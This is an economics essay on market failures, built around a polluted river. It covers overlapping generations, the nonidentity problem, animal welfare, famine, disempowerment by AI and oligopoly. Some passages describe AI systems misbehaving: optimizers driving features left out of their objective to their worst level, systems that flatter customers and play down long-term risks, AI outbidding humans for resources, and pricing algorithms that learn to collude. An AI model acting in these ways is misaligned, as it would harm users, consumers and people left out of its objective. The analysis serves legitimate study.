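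The temptation to understate the harm grows with the number of people affected. One household among 10,000 has almost no effect on how long the filters run, but its answer determines how much it pays. If victims receive compensation instead, they have reason to exaggerate. Polluters also have private information. Duggan and Roberts point out in *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution* that the efficient level of emissions depends on firms' costs and revenues, which regulators typically don't know, and that firms may behave strategically when a scheme relies on them for information.

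Having an AI agent represent the brewery doesn't remove the brewery's incentive to understate what clean water is worth to it. An agent that aims only to get the brewery the best result will understate the value too, perhaps more skilfully. An agent that refuses to lie would help, but the brewery would then have a reason to use a different one. Nobody asks the fish what clean water is worth to them, so the calculation treats it as worth nothing to them.

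### When a change in price does the damage

So far the damage has passed through the water. People also affect one another through prices, and economists long regarded those effects as harmless to efficiency. If a new bakery pushes up the price of flour by a cent a kilo, and the town buys 1,000 kilos, buyers lose $10 and sellers gain $10, so the gain and loss cancel. Buyers and sellers also adjust their plans slightly, but this makes almost no difference to them because they had already chosen the best plans at the old price.

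Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed that the gains and losses from price changes generally stop cancelling when people lack information or can't insure themselves. Suppose shirt labels may be false and customers know only the average quality of the shirts on sale. Every dyer slightly influences that average, which affects every customer, but nobody pays or is paid for changing it, so it is an externality like smoke. A change in the price of honest dyeing alters how many honest dyers stay in business, and therefore the average quality. Customers gain or lose as a result, and no opposite effect on anyone else offsets this.

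Their test is to introduce a small tax or subsidy, compensate everyone for its effects, and see whether the government has money left over. Starting from no tax, the leftover revenue changes at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \Pi^t - B^t,$$

where $\Pi^t$ is the increase in firms' profits that comes from changes in unpriced variables, such as average quality, and $B^t$ is the extra money households need to make up for such changes. A market outcome can be efficient only if the two are equal. With no unpriced variables both are zero, but otherwise it would take a coincidence. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's model of hidden quality, any small tax that raises average quality does some good.

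Insurance is another example. Insured drivers don't bear the full cost of their accidents, so they take less care, which raises everyone's premiums. A small tax on alcohol can then make everyone better off. But as the tax rises, people give up drinks that were worth more to them than they cost to make, so the tax should stop rising when the added loss equals the added benefit of fewer accidents.

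The result keeps most of the first theorem's assumptions. Competitive firms and households do the best they can at given prices, supply equals demand, and all profits go to people in the economy. Greenwald and Stiglitz also assume that small price changes cause only small changes in behaviour, and that the government can compensate those who lose. If the government can't tell which class of consumer a person belongs to, it has to compensate people through taxes on goods, and in general there must be more taxable goods than classes. Greenwald and Stiglitz leave aside whether a real legislature would pass the right tax.

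Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1985, published 1986) reached a related result in *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations* for an economy where people trade financial assets but can't insure against everything. They assume that each asset pays out in one particular good. In almost all such economies, a planner could make everyone better off, once prices adjust, by slightly reshuffling the assets people already hold, without creating any new kind of insurance.

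*General equilibrium with incomplete markets* (Magill and Quinzii, 2023) explains the result with a model of saving. Everyone saves the same amount this year, and firms use the savings as capital next year. Some people will turn out to be able to work a lot and others only a little, and nobody can insure against this. Suppose the lucky half can supply 3 units of labour and the unlucky half 1, and everyone has 2 units of savings. If labour and savings both earn 10 a unit, the lucky have an income of 50 and the unlucky 30.

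Suppose a planner makes everyone save slightly less. Capital becomes scarcer, so the return on it rises, say to 11, and wages fall to 9. The lucky now have 49 and the unlucky 31. These figures leave out the direct effect of saving less, which is nearly offset by the pleasure of spending more this year, since people had already chosen the best balance. Average income is the same, but the gap has narrowed. People who dislike risk and don't yet know which group they will be in prefer this, because the change in prices partly substitutes for the missing insurance. No saver would bring it about alone, because one person's savings don't affect wages.

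This kind of missing market matters for people who might lose their income to AI. If workers can't insure against a fall in the value of their skills, a firm's investment in automation may change a risk they can't trade, and the firm has no reason to take that into account. But the lower wages in Magill and Quinzii's example benefit everyone only because everyone has savings. A person who had only labour would lose in either case, going from 30 to 27 or from 10 to 9. A planner would have to compensate that person, and Magill and Quinzii report that a planner can be sure of improving everyone's position with taxes on assets only if there are more kinds of asset than people. So any actual government may be unable to achieve the improvement that the theorems show is possible.

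The theorems also count only households. A subsidy that made shirt labels more reliable might save some fish, but only as a side effect.

### One optimizer with something left out

Economists describe the river as lacking a price. AI safety researchers have studied nearly the same problem as a gap in an objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about $L$ features of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the features. The paper examines what happens to the person as the robot keeps improving the world according to its objective.

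Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and adds the four together. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 of each. But well-being is hard to measure, so suppose the designer tells the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. It ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

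The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose the river were still cleaner than the worst it could be. The robot could give up some of that cleanliness, use the freed resources to make more cloth, and score higher, so its process would not have settled down yet. The result doesn't depend on how the robot searches or on any hostility towards the river.

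The lowest level may not be so bad. If the worst that could happen to the river is a faint smell, the extra cloth might be worth it. The second theorem gives conditions under which the result is certain to be bad. It assumes that the person would always like more of each feature and that more of any feature uses up resources. Write $U(s)$ for the person's utility in state $s$, and $C(s) \leq 0$ for the condition that the state is feasible. Suppose that for every level of utility $u$ the set

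$$\{s : C(s) \leq 0 \text{ and } U(s) \geq u\}$$

is compact, which loosely means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any $u$, however low, there is some floor such that if an omitted feature can fall below that floor, the robot eventually brings the person's utility down to $u$ or less. If the set is not compact for some $u$, the guarantee fails. Diminishing returns are the natural reason for it to hold. Each extra metre of cloth adds less to a full wardrobe, but the robot keeps giving up river to make it.

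The dye works' system ignores the laundry completely, yet the net gain is 12, which is better than no dyeing at all. The damage stops at 6 units because a seventh would lose money. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the robot keeps finding ways to turn the omitted feature into something it wants until that feature hits its floor. Which description fits better depends largely on whether a capable system would keep finding new uses for the river. If it can use the water to cool a data centre once dyeing is no longer profitable, the theorem describes the outcome better than the simple profit formula.

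An objective can include everything a person cares about and still lead to a bad outcome if it weighs those features differently than the person does. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction. When the set of possible outcomes is bounded, some objective of this kind leads to a result worth at most $\eta$ to the person if and only if the Pareto frontier, where no feature can improve without another getting worse, contains a point worth at most $\eta$ to them.

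Cross and colleagues add that this shows only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. In the river example, a wrong price is still better than none. If the dye works pays 1 per unit instead of the correct 4, it chooses 5.5 units and the net gain is 13.75, compared with 12 when it pays nothing.

### Several optimizers with the same thing left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has no rivals. Suppose instead that several dye works share a river, and that none can do better by changing its own plan. If the river were still above its worst state and one firm could profit by using up a little more of it, that firm would change its plan, which contradicts the assumption. So the argument for the first theorem also applies under competition to a feature that every objective omits, provided that some firm can always gain by using it up.

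If even one objective includes the feature, the argument is no longer conclusive. A brewery that needs clean water may pay to protect it, but it must also be able to affect what happens upstream, for example by buying rights. If it can't, it will get dirty water.

The second theorem is harder to extend because it assumes that the robot raises its objective as high as possible. Competing firms stop one another from doing this. When one dye works wins a customer, another loses one, so no firm comes near the profit it could make alone, and the theorem no longer guarantees a terrible result. But the river isn't necessarily safe, because the firms may use up more of it as they try to outdo each other.

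Competition can correct some biases. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* describes a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each favouring a different company's drugs. Every drug has one maker, so a bias towards one company's drug is a bias against the others'. These biases can cancel out, so that the average of the systems' objectives matches the doctor's own aims. Averaging doesn't correct an omission that every system shares, such as leaving out the river.

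Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies also depend on having one person in charge. In one, that person watches the robot and keeps revising its objective to include whichever features currently matter most. This is guaranteed to help if the robot doesn't waste resources, the features aren't all equally important at the margin, and the world changes slowly enough for the person to keep up. Nobody is in that position among competing firms, because each owner can revise only one system's instructions. An owner who adds the river to them bears the cost alone.

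Their other remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted feature at its present level while it improves the rest. For the river, a government could come close to this by forbidding dye works to make the water any dirtier. The robot's objective could then leave out the fish without harming them. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that it is hard to protect a large set of features when nobody knows everything in it. A rule about dye, for example, would not protect fish from water that was too warm.

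## Future people, animals and people without income as traders

The rules and prices that might protect the river all come from people who are alive now. In the model behind the welfare theorems, everyone trades in a single market, including people not yet born. They trade once, at the start, for goods at every date and in every possible turn of events, and afterwards they only deliver what they promised. The people who will live beside the river in 2086 would take part in that trade, with something to sell and a wish to buy clean water for that year.

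Future people can't take part in today's markets, and that alone would keep those markets from serving them. Economists studying economies in which new people keep arriving also found a different market failure, which would remain even if everyone who will ever live could trade today.

### An inefficient equilibrium without an externality

Maurice Allais in 1947 and Paul Samuelson in 1958 independently described an economy in which people grow old and die and new people are always being born. Karl Shell, who analysed it in 1971, named it the *overlapping-generations* model.

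Ryan (2016), in *Economics 8107 Macroeconomic Theory Recitation 1*, gives a simple example. One person is born in each period and lives for two. Everyone has 4 loaves when young and 2 when old, and bread doesn't keep. Utility is the logarithm of the amount eaten when young plus the logarithm of the amount eaten when old. This ranks bundles in the same order as the product of the two amounts, so eating 4 loaves and then 2 scores 8.

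A young person would like to lend a loaf now and get one back in old age, but has nobody to lend it to. Today's old people will be dead when the loan falls due, and the people who will be young then haven't been born. So everyone eats their own bread. Suppose instead that each young person gives one loaf to whoever is old at the time. Everyone then eats 3 loaves when young and 3 when old, which scores 9, and the person who was already old at the start gets 3 loaves instead of 2. Everyone gains, even though nobody was harming anyone else or had any power over prices before the change.

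The proof of the first theorem fails when it adds up the value of everyone's bread. People are content with 4 loaves and then 2 only if a loaf next period costs twice as much as a loaf now, so the prices from opening day onwards are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At these prices, someone born in the first period has bread worth 4 + 4 = 8, while 3 loaves in each period would cost 3 + 6 = 9. The better bundle costs more than they have, as the proof requires. But six loaves a period are worth 6 + 12 + 24 and so on, without limit. The proposed bundles and the existing ones both have infinite total value, so it doesn't follow that the proposal needs more bread than exists. Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, locates the failure at this step and adds that the theorem does hold for an infinite number of people if the total value of everything they own is finite.

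If the world ended after a hundred periods, the scheme would harm the last young person, who would hand over a loaf and never get one back, so eating one's own bread would be efficient again. Shell, in *Overlapping Generations*, attributes the failure solely to the unbounded horizon. *Existence and Calculation of Optimal Equilibria on Overlapping Generations Economies* (2025) similarly traces the model's unusual properties to its "double infinity" of households and dated goods.

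An endless future doesn't always cause inefficiency. If people have 2 loaves when young and 4 when old, prices halve each period and all the bread there will ever be is worth 12 of today's loaves. Moving to 3 and 3 would help everyone except the person who is old at the start, who would lose a loaf, so the equilibrium is efficient. Roughly, inefficiency arises when the interest rate is below the rate of population growth. In Ryan's version, a loaf lent would return half a loaf, an interest rate of minus 50%, and the population doesn't grow. *Dynamic Efficiency and Inefficiency in a Class of Overlapping-Generations Economies* (Hellwig, 2024) uses a risk-adjusted form of this comparison for economies with several assets. It is harder to tell whether any real economy is inefficient in this way. *Low safe interest rates* (Bloise and Reichlin, 2023) disputes some recent claims about what can be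 inferred from comparing safe interest rates with average growth.

Adding land would repair the example. A field that yields a loaf every period forever would be infinitely valuable at the prices above (1 + 2 + 4 and so on), and no young person could afford it, so those prices couldn't last. Money, or a tax on the young that pays for pensions, would also work. Pingle and Tesfatsion (1991), in *Overlapping generations, intermediation, and the First Welfare Theorem*, argue that a profit-seeking firm could do it too. Suppose a bank offers young people an interest rate of minus 20%. Each of them wants to deposit 0.75 loaves and gets 0.6 back in old age. In every period the bank collects 0.75 from the young, pays 0.6 to the old and keeps 0.15. There are always new depositors, so it can always repay the old from new deposits. Pingle and Tesfatsion show that the economy can't stay without trade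 once such a firm exists. If the firm aims to maximize its smallest dividend, the only steady equilibrium is efficient.

So profit-seeking systems, human or artificial, would have a reason to fix this failure, but the fix would not help the river. Like a pension, it moves bread from later generations to earlier ones, whereas preserving the river requires people alive now to leave something for those who come later.

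### Owning, signing and refusing

Acemoglu's second example has no births or deaths, so it separates the problem of infinity from the absence of the unborn. Households stand in an endless row, and each owns one unit of its own good. Each likes its own good and its next neighbour's equally well. If all prices are equal, nobody has a reason to trade. But if every household after the first passes its good to the one before it, the first household ends up with two units and all the others still have one. The equilibrium without trade is therefore inefficient, even though all the households could meet on the same day and sign any contract they liked.

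The reverse case is what matters for the river. If everyone knew that the world would end in 2087, there would be no infinite sums, but the people of 2086 would still be unable to trade in today's market.

Unlike traders, future people own nothing yet, they can't sign a promise to pay out of what they will earn, and nobody needs their consent before acting in ways that affect them. The last of these is probably the most serious problem. A penniless household with a right to clean water can stop a dye works from polluting it, or make the owner pay for permission, but someone who isn't born can't do either.

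Real people start with the soil, machines, rivers and debts their predecessors left them. The bread examples obscure this because each new person arrives with loaves that nobody had to leave for them. If the dye works ruins the river in 2030, people born later start with a worse river, and a model that takes their endowments as given doesn't count the damage as a loss imposed on them.

Governments can get around part of this by borrowing. Suppose the state sells bonds to pay for filters, and keeps replacing old bonds with new ones until the people of 2086 pay taxes to cover the interest. They get clean water and bear some of its cost, which is roughly the trade they would have wanted. Shell notes that in overlapping-generations economies nobody ever has to pay off the public debt. But the living still choose what the borrowed money buys, and a government could just as easily spend it on fireworks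 and leave the people of 2086 with the bill and a dirty river.

### When the bargain decides who exists

If the people of 2086 could send a lawyer back to negotiate with the dye works, it would be unclear who her clients were.

Filters would raise the price of cloth and change who works where. That would change which couples meet and when they conceive, though only slightly at first. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different child. After sixty years, the people living beside the clean river would be almost entirely different from those who would have lived beside the dirty one. So if the lawyer represents the people beside the dirty river, her clients owe their existence to the lack of filters. As long as they are glad to be alive, they have no reason of their own to want her to succeed.

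Philosophers call this the *nonidentity problem*. In the best-known version, by Derek Parfit, a community uses up its resources, and life is slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The people who live in the bad period would never have been born if the community had conserved its resources. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the difficulty comes from combining this fact with the natural idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If the later lives are worth living, the depletion seems bad for nobody, though most people feel sure it was wrong.

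The Pareto criterion compares outcomes person by person. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, ask whether two people with one unit of food each are better or worse off than one person with two units. The usual criterion gives no answer, because one of the people exists in only one outcome. Golosov and colleagues propose two replacements, the first of which, *A-efficiency*, compares only people who are alive in both outcomes. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, who also use both concepts, call an allocation A-efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone alive in both better off without making anyone alive in both worse off. The second, *P-efficiency*, counts everyone who might ever exist, so it requires a utility for not being born, which Golosov and colleagues decline to specify.

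Neither A-efficiency nor P-efficiency offers the river much protection. Suppose installing filters would take a crumb of bread from each person now alive, that the living don't care what happens after them, and that entirely different people would exist in 2086 depending on whether the filters were installed. A-efficiency compares outcomes only for people who exist in both, which here means the living, and each of them has a crumb more without the filters. The dirty river is therefore efficient and the clean one inefficient, however foul the water gets. Under P-efficiency, if every life in question is better than not being born, both outcomes are efficient, because switching from either to the other would prevent someone from existing.

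Golosov and colleagues do recover a version of the first theorem. The outcome is efficient in both senses if each family handles its own affairs efficiently, families trade with one another at common prices, and no family's actions affect another except through prices. A family can handle its affairs efficiently through perfect altruism, or through contracts so complete that parents in effect dictate what their children do. They also find that a growing population's demand for scarce land causes no inefficiency by itself, whereas pollution can. The river fails the third condition because people outside the dyer's family will also drink from it.

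Some philosophers accept that the depletion wasn't wrong. A more common answer is to drop the idea that a bad outcome must be bad for someone, and to compare total well-being instead, whoever enjoys it. On this view the dirty river is worse, but an enormous population with lives barely worth living can also be better than a smaller, thriving one, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Other philosophers argue that an act can wrong people without leaving them worse off than they would have been. Others think the argument misuses probability, because before conception, a particular person may be no more likely to exist with the dirty river than with the clean one.

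Which of these answers we accept affects how the river could get a defender. A bargain needs particular parties, and the nonidentity problem takes those away. A rule that whoever lives here shall have clean water doesn't depend on who they turn out to be, and it fits the view that someone can be wronged without being made worse off. The problem also doesn't apply to everyone in 2086, because some of them are already alive. A girl who is five today will be sixty-five by then, and filters would plainly be good for her. Most of the fish have yet to hatch, and dirty water changes which ones will, so the problem still applies to them.

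### Animals as goods and as parties

Most economic models treat a trout as a good, valued for food or sport or because people like knowing it is there. Alexis Carlier and Nicolas Treich argued in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics* (2020) that this is hard to reconcile with economics' utilitarian roots, since animals can also feel pain and pleasure. They proposed that economists should at least sometimes count the welfare of sentient animals directly, and not only to the extent that people care about it.

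Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson had done this in 1992 in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs*, which put the welfare of animals that people use for food and research into the measure of social welfare itself. The method is easy to try on the river. In the earlier example, the dye works earned $12q - q^2$ from $q$ units of activity and cost the laundry $4q$. Suppose each unit also costs the fish 2, on some scale that makes their suffering comparable with the laundry's losses, and give the fish a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Total welfare is

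$$12q - q^2 - 4q - 2\alpha q,$$

which is highest at $q = 4 - \alpha$. With no weight on the fish the best level is 4, with full weight it is 3, and with a weight of 0.01 it is 3.99. In a sum, unlike in the Pareto test, the size of the weight matters, and a small weight buys only a small amount of protection. But a sum can also require filters that cost the dyer money, which the Pareto test never does.

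In a 2021 model that builds on Blackorby and Donaldson's approach, Romain Espinosa and Treich found that giving more weight to animals increases the amount of meat people should eat if the animals' lives are worth living, and reduces it if they aren't. Suppose a fish farm's benefit to people from $n$ thousand fish, after costs, is $12n - n^2$. A planner who ignores the fish's welfare would choose $n = 6$. If each thousand fish have lives worth 2 in total, a planner who gives them full weight would choose 7, because more fish means more good lives. If their lives are worth minus 2, the planner would choose 5.

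The answer therefore depends heavily on whether farm animals' lives are worth living, which no market reveals. In a survey by Espinosa and Treich, experts on farm animals and people who often eat meat were more likely to think that these lives are worth living. The experts may think so because they know more, and the meat-eaters may think so because they prefer to believe it. The answer also depends on how one counts new lives. Blackorby, Walter Bossert and Donaldson developed a principle under which an extra life adds to the total only if it is better than some *critical level*. If that level is 3 per thousand fish, lives worth 2 count as minus 1, and the planner again wants fewer than 6.

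Governments more often decide such questions by *cost-benefit analysis*, which adds up what a project is worth in money to everyone it affects. In *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1986), Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae pointed out that an analyst must first decide who counts as "everyone", and that analysts often did so without discussing it. For example, if better locks prevent the theft of a bicycle worth $100 to its owner and $40 to the thief, the analyst must decide whether to subtract the thief's loss, which would reduce the benefit from $100 to $60.

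William Trumbull replied in 1990 that the principles behind cost-benefit analysis already give the analyst guidance, and Richard Zerbe argued in 1991 that standing should depend on legal rights. Zerbe's rule works well for the burglar, who has no right to the bicycle. It works much less well for the fish, because the analysis would leave them out wherever the law gives them no rights, even though one reason to do the analysis might be to find out whether the law should change.

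Even interests that an analyst counts may get little weight. Analysts usually discount future amounts, and at 3% a year a harm of $1,000 in sixty years counts as about $170 today. Similarly, if the analyst measures a benefit by what someone would pay for it, a person with no money adds nothing to the total, even when the benefit is staying alive.

### An efficient famine

The usual proofs that an equilibrium exists assume that everyone could survive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993) drop this assumption in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* and work out how a perfectly competitive market affects people who need to sell their labour to eat.

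Their main example is a farming economy in which growing food takes land and labour in fixed proportions. To illustrate with numbers, suppose there are 100 people and 150 acres. Each person needs one ration of food a year to live, and growing a ration takes one acre and half a year's work. Fifty people own 3 acres each and the other fifty own nothing. The land can produce 150 rations a year, which is 50 more than everyone needs to live.

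Farming all the land takes only 75 workers. With 100 people looking for work, competition pushes the wage down, but it can't go below one ration a year, because nobody could live on less and keep working. At that wage an acre rents for half a ration. The fifty landowners all work, and each eats 2.5 rations, one from wages and 1.5 from rent. Twenty-five of the landless find jobs and eat one ration each. The other twenty-five starve, and the labour market clears only because their deaths reduce the number of people looking for work to 75.

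This outcome is Pareto efficient when everyone is counted. The survivors are eating all 150 rations, and keeping the other twenty-five people alive would reduce each landowner to 2 rations. There is no monopoly, externality or missing information. Coles and Hammond conclude that such a famine isn't a market failure in the economist's sense, and that Pareto efficiency is an inadequate ethical standard without some judgement about distribution. They prove that the standard theorems still hold in a large population, where one person's survival or death has little effect on the totals.

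Easier negotiation wouldn't help the starving either. In economics, a group can *block* an outcome if its members could all do better using only what they own. Fifty people with no land can't grow anything, so they can't block an outcome in which they starve. Private charity might save some of them, but Coles and Hammond note that each donor would prefer the others to pay.

Redistribution does work. If everyone had 1.5 acres, all 100 people could feed themselves. A two-thirds tax on rents could also pay for one ration per person, leaving each landowner with 2 rations. Subsidizing food, surprisingly, saves nobody. The harvest is still 150 rations and takes 75 workers, so producers' prices rise by the amount of the subsidy, and the taxes that fund it cancel the gain. Coles and Hammond point out that this result depends on the fixed proportions of land and labour. Their model also ignores the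 fact that famines develop over months, but they doubt that including time would change the main conclusions.

Suppose, in the same model, that a machine halves the work in each ration, so that farming all the land takes only 37.5 workers. The landowners can now do all the work themselves, so the wage falls to zero, each landowner eats 3 rations, and all fifty landless people die, even though the harvest hasn't changed. If the machine also halves the land each ration needs, the harvest doubles to 300 rations and farming takes 75 workers again, but twenty-five people still starve. In a real economy, landless people would have more ways to earn a living, since rich landowners would probably also want cooks, nurses and musicians. But that works only if people can still do some work better or more cheaply than machines.

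### When nobody needs the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to whole societies. It reports that in the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because someone needs their work. The paper calls this *implicit* alignment, in contrast to deliberate methods such as voting, strikes and boycotts.

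The farm shows how much such dependence can be worth. Before the machine arrives, the fifty landowners can produce only 100 rations by themselves. If all fifty landless people refused to work for less, they could demand as much as 50 rations, exactly enough to keep all of them alive. Hunger would make a strike hard to sustain, but the threat is real because the landowners would lose by it. Once the machine arrives, the landowners can produce all 150 rations by themselves, so a strike no longer threatens them.

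According to the paper, competition is likely to push firms to replace people with AI even if their managers would rather keep them. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a person takes years to train. Employing people also involves taxes and safety standards that have few equivalents for AI. If people expect machines to take over a job, they stop training for it, which makes the switch come sooner. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content.

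The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may stay rich through investments or government payments while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated. If human labour becomes worthless and AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition gives them no reason to hand over ownership, since they can let AI systems make as much money as possible without supervising them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, people could make more systems so cheaply that wages would fall to the cost of running one, or governments could tax those wages heavily. On this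 view, the likely result is an extreme concentration of wealth among people, with humanity as a whole still in charge.

This is a fairly strong reply about humanity as a whole, but it offers very little to people without income. By its own account, only a small fraction of people will own the capital. After the machine arrives at the farm, human beings own all the land and eat all the food, but half of them are dead. The point about wages is also a problem for anyone who still lives by working. If AI systems can do a job for the price of the electricity and computing they use, a person competing with them can't charge much more than that, and keeping a person alive costs more.

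A defender of the paper could answer that owning something isn't the same as controlling it. Owners may let AI systems choose their investments, their suppliers and eventually their purchases, and if those systems pursue slightly wrong goals, the owners' wealth will slowly go to things they don't want. The critical notes contain a stronger version of this argument, in which about twenty companies develop advanced AI, hundreds more adapt and sell it, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on truthful systems deploy less AI and lose ground. The notes still put the likelihood that everyone loses power despite technical alignment being solved at about a tenth of that of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They include no calculation for this estimate, so it is best read as one person's considered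 guess.

The two sides also disagree about whether a gradual pace helps. The notes argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with a clearer view of the problem and help from powerful AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies in effect that each loss makes the next harder to resist, because those who gain economically can use their money to shape laws and opinion. The second argument seems better for people who live by their work. On the farm, a tax on rents would save everyone whether it came before or after the machine, but the landless have something to bargain with only until the machine arrives. They can't save up to buy land in the meantime, because their wage is exactly one ration. Their best chance is to win the tax while the landowners still need them, and then hope the landowners keep paying it.

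## What competition does to a value without a price

Landowners can pay the bare minimum when more people need work than there are jobs. Sellers come under similar pressure when buyers can go elsewhere, which is the main reason to expect price-taking in large markets. This pressure acts on things that have a price, so a river without one may be no better off and can easily be worse off.

### Why crowds make price-takers

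In the earlier example, A owns 4 metres of cloth and B owns 4 loaves. If they are the only two traders, nothing forces them to trade at a rate of one metre per loaf. A might be the better bargainer and end with 3 metres and 3 loaves, written (3, 3), leaving B with (1, 1). B is still better off than without a trade and has nobody else to trade with.

Now add a second A and a second B, and suppose both As insist on (3, 3). The two Bs can trade with only one of the As. Together these three own 4 metres and 8 loaves. If the A takes (2.2, 4.4) and each B takes (0.9, 1.8), A's utility rises from 3 to about 3.11 and each B's from 1 to about 1.27. The other A is left with cloth and no bread, so each A has a reason to offer the Bs better terms before this happens.

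Francis Edgeworth described this process in 1881. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that as the number of traders of each type grows, the set of outcomes that no group can block shrinks to the competitive equilibria. Here, the only competitive equilibrium gives everyone (2, 2). A trader in a large crowd may as well treat the price as fixed, because anyone who asks for more loses their partners.

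The Bs got better terms because they could take their bread from one A to another. The fish have nothing to take elsewhere, and the dirty water reaches them whichever dyer gets the order. Having many dyers also doesn't bring many traders into the market for clean water, which, as Arrow pointed out, may have only one buyer and one seller.

### When monopoly is better for the river

Suppose that when $q$ units of dyed cloth are on sale, buyers will pay $12 - q$ for the last one. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 of harm to the river, which nobody pays for. If someone has managed to put the harm in money, the net gain is

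$$W(q) = \int_0^q (12 - x - 2 - 4)\,dx = 6q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2.$$

The best output is 6 units, with a net gain of 18. Competition pushes the price down to the private cost of 2, so buyers take 10 units and the net gain is only 10. A monopolist maximizes $(12 - q - 2)q$ by selling 5 units at a price of 7, and the net gain is 17.5, nearly the best possible.

Augustin Cournot's model of oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, covers the cases between these extremes. Each of $n$ identical firms chooses how much to make, taking the others' output as given, and total output is $10n/(n+1)$.

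| Firms | Output | Price | Gain to buyers and sellers | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 37.5 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 44.4 | 26.7 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 49.5 | 36 | 13.5 |
| Very many | 10 | 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Every extra firm increases the gain to the people who trade, but from the third firm on, the added harm to the river is greater than the added gain.

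Monopoly does well here because free pollution makes output too high and market power makes it too low, so the two faults partly cancel. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated the general point in 1956, in their theory of the *second best*. If something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, which is critical of the theory, explains that violating another condition could even be an improvement.

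If each unit does $k$ of harm, the net gain is $50 - 10k$ under competition and $37.5 - 5k$ under monopoly, so monopoly is better only when $k$ is above 2.5. When $k$ is 1, the net gain is 40 under competition and 32.5 under monopoly.

Monopoly also cuts the buyers' share of the gains from 50 to 12.5 and gives the owner a profit of 25. Anyone who could afford cloth at 2 but not at 7 goes without, so a monopoly that helps the fish can hurt people with low incomes.

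James Buchanan concluded in 1969 that a pollution tax can reduce welfare when the polluter is a monopolist. In the example, a tax of 4 per unit cuts output under competition from 10 to the best level, 6. The same tax makes a monopolist cut output from 5 to 3, which lowers the net gain from 17.5 to 13.5. To get the monopolist to produce 6, the government would have to pay it 2 per unit, even though every unit harms the river.

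Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, found that Pigouvian taxes can still help where market power causes only a small distortion. In Cournot's model with the numbers above, a tax of 4 lowers welfare with one or two firms and raises it with four or more. With three firms, welfare doesn't change, because output falls from 7.5 to 4.5 and both are 1.5 away from the optimum of 6.

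Economists disagree about what to do about this. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, argues that the effect of any one policy depends on its context. He disputes the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that it is generally best to meet the efficiency conditions one at a time wherever possible. Lipsey's position seems right, at least for the river. Knowing that AI systems will make an industry more competitive isn't enough to tell whether the industry will do more good or more harm.

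Monopoly is still not a good way to protect a river. Suppose filters that cost 1 per unit would prevent all the harm. A dyer who competes at a price of 2 can't install them and stay in business. A monopolist can, since its profit would fall only from 25 to 20.25, but the river is protected only if the owner chooses to install them. If a law requires filters from everyone, the price under competition is 3, buyers take 9 units, and the net gain is 40.5. A monopolist with filters would sell 4.5 units, for a net gain of about 30.4. Competition therefore prevents owners from protecting the river voluntarily, but it produces a larger net gain than monopoly once a law requires them to protect it.

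### Pricing algorithms that stop competing

AI sellers won't necessarily push prices down to cost. Two dye works with a cost of 2 could both charge 7 and split the monopoly profit of 25, earning 12.5 each per period. One of them could charge slightly less, take all the customers and earn almost 25, but only once if the other then drops its price to 2 for good. Let $\delta$ be the weight a firm puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. Sharing is worth $12.5/(1-\delta)$, which is at least 25 if $\delta$ is at least ½. With $n$ firms the condition becomes

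$$\delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Five firms would need a $\delta$ of at least 0.8, because each gets a smaller share from cooperating but could still take the whole market by undercutting.

The firms don't have to talk to each other for this to work, and simple programs can learn it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two such programs compete in a simulated market for slightly different products. The programs used *Q-learning*, a form of trial-and-error learning. Each kept a table with a score for every price it might charge, given the prices both had charged in the previous period. After each period, it adjusted the score of the price it had just charged towards the profit it had earned plus the discounted score of its best next price. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 scores.

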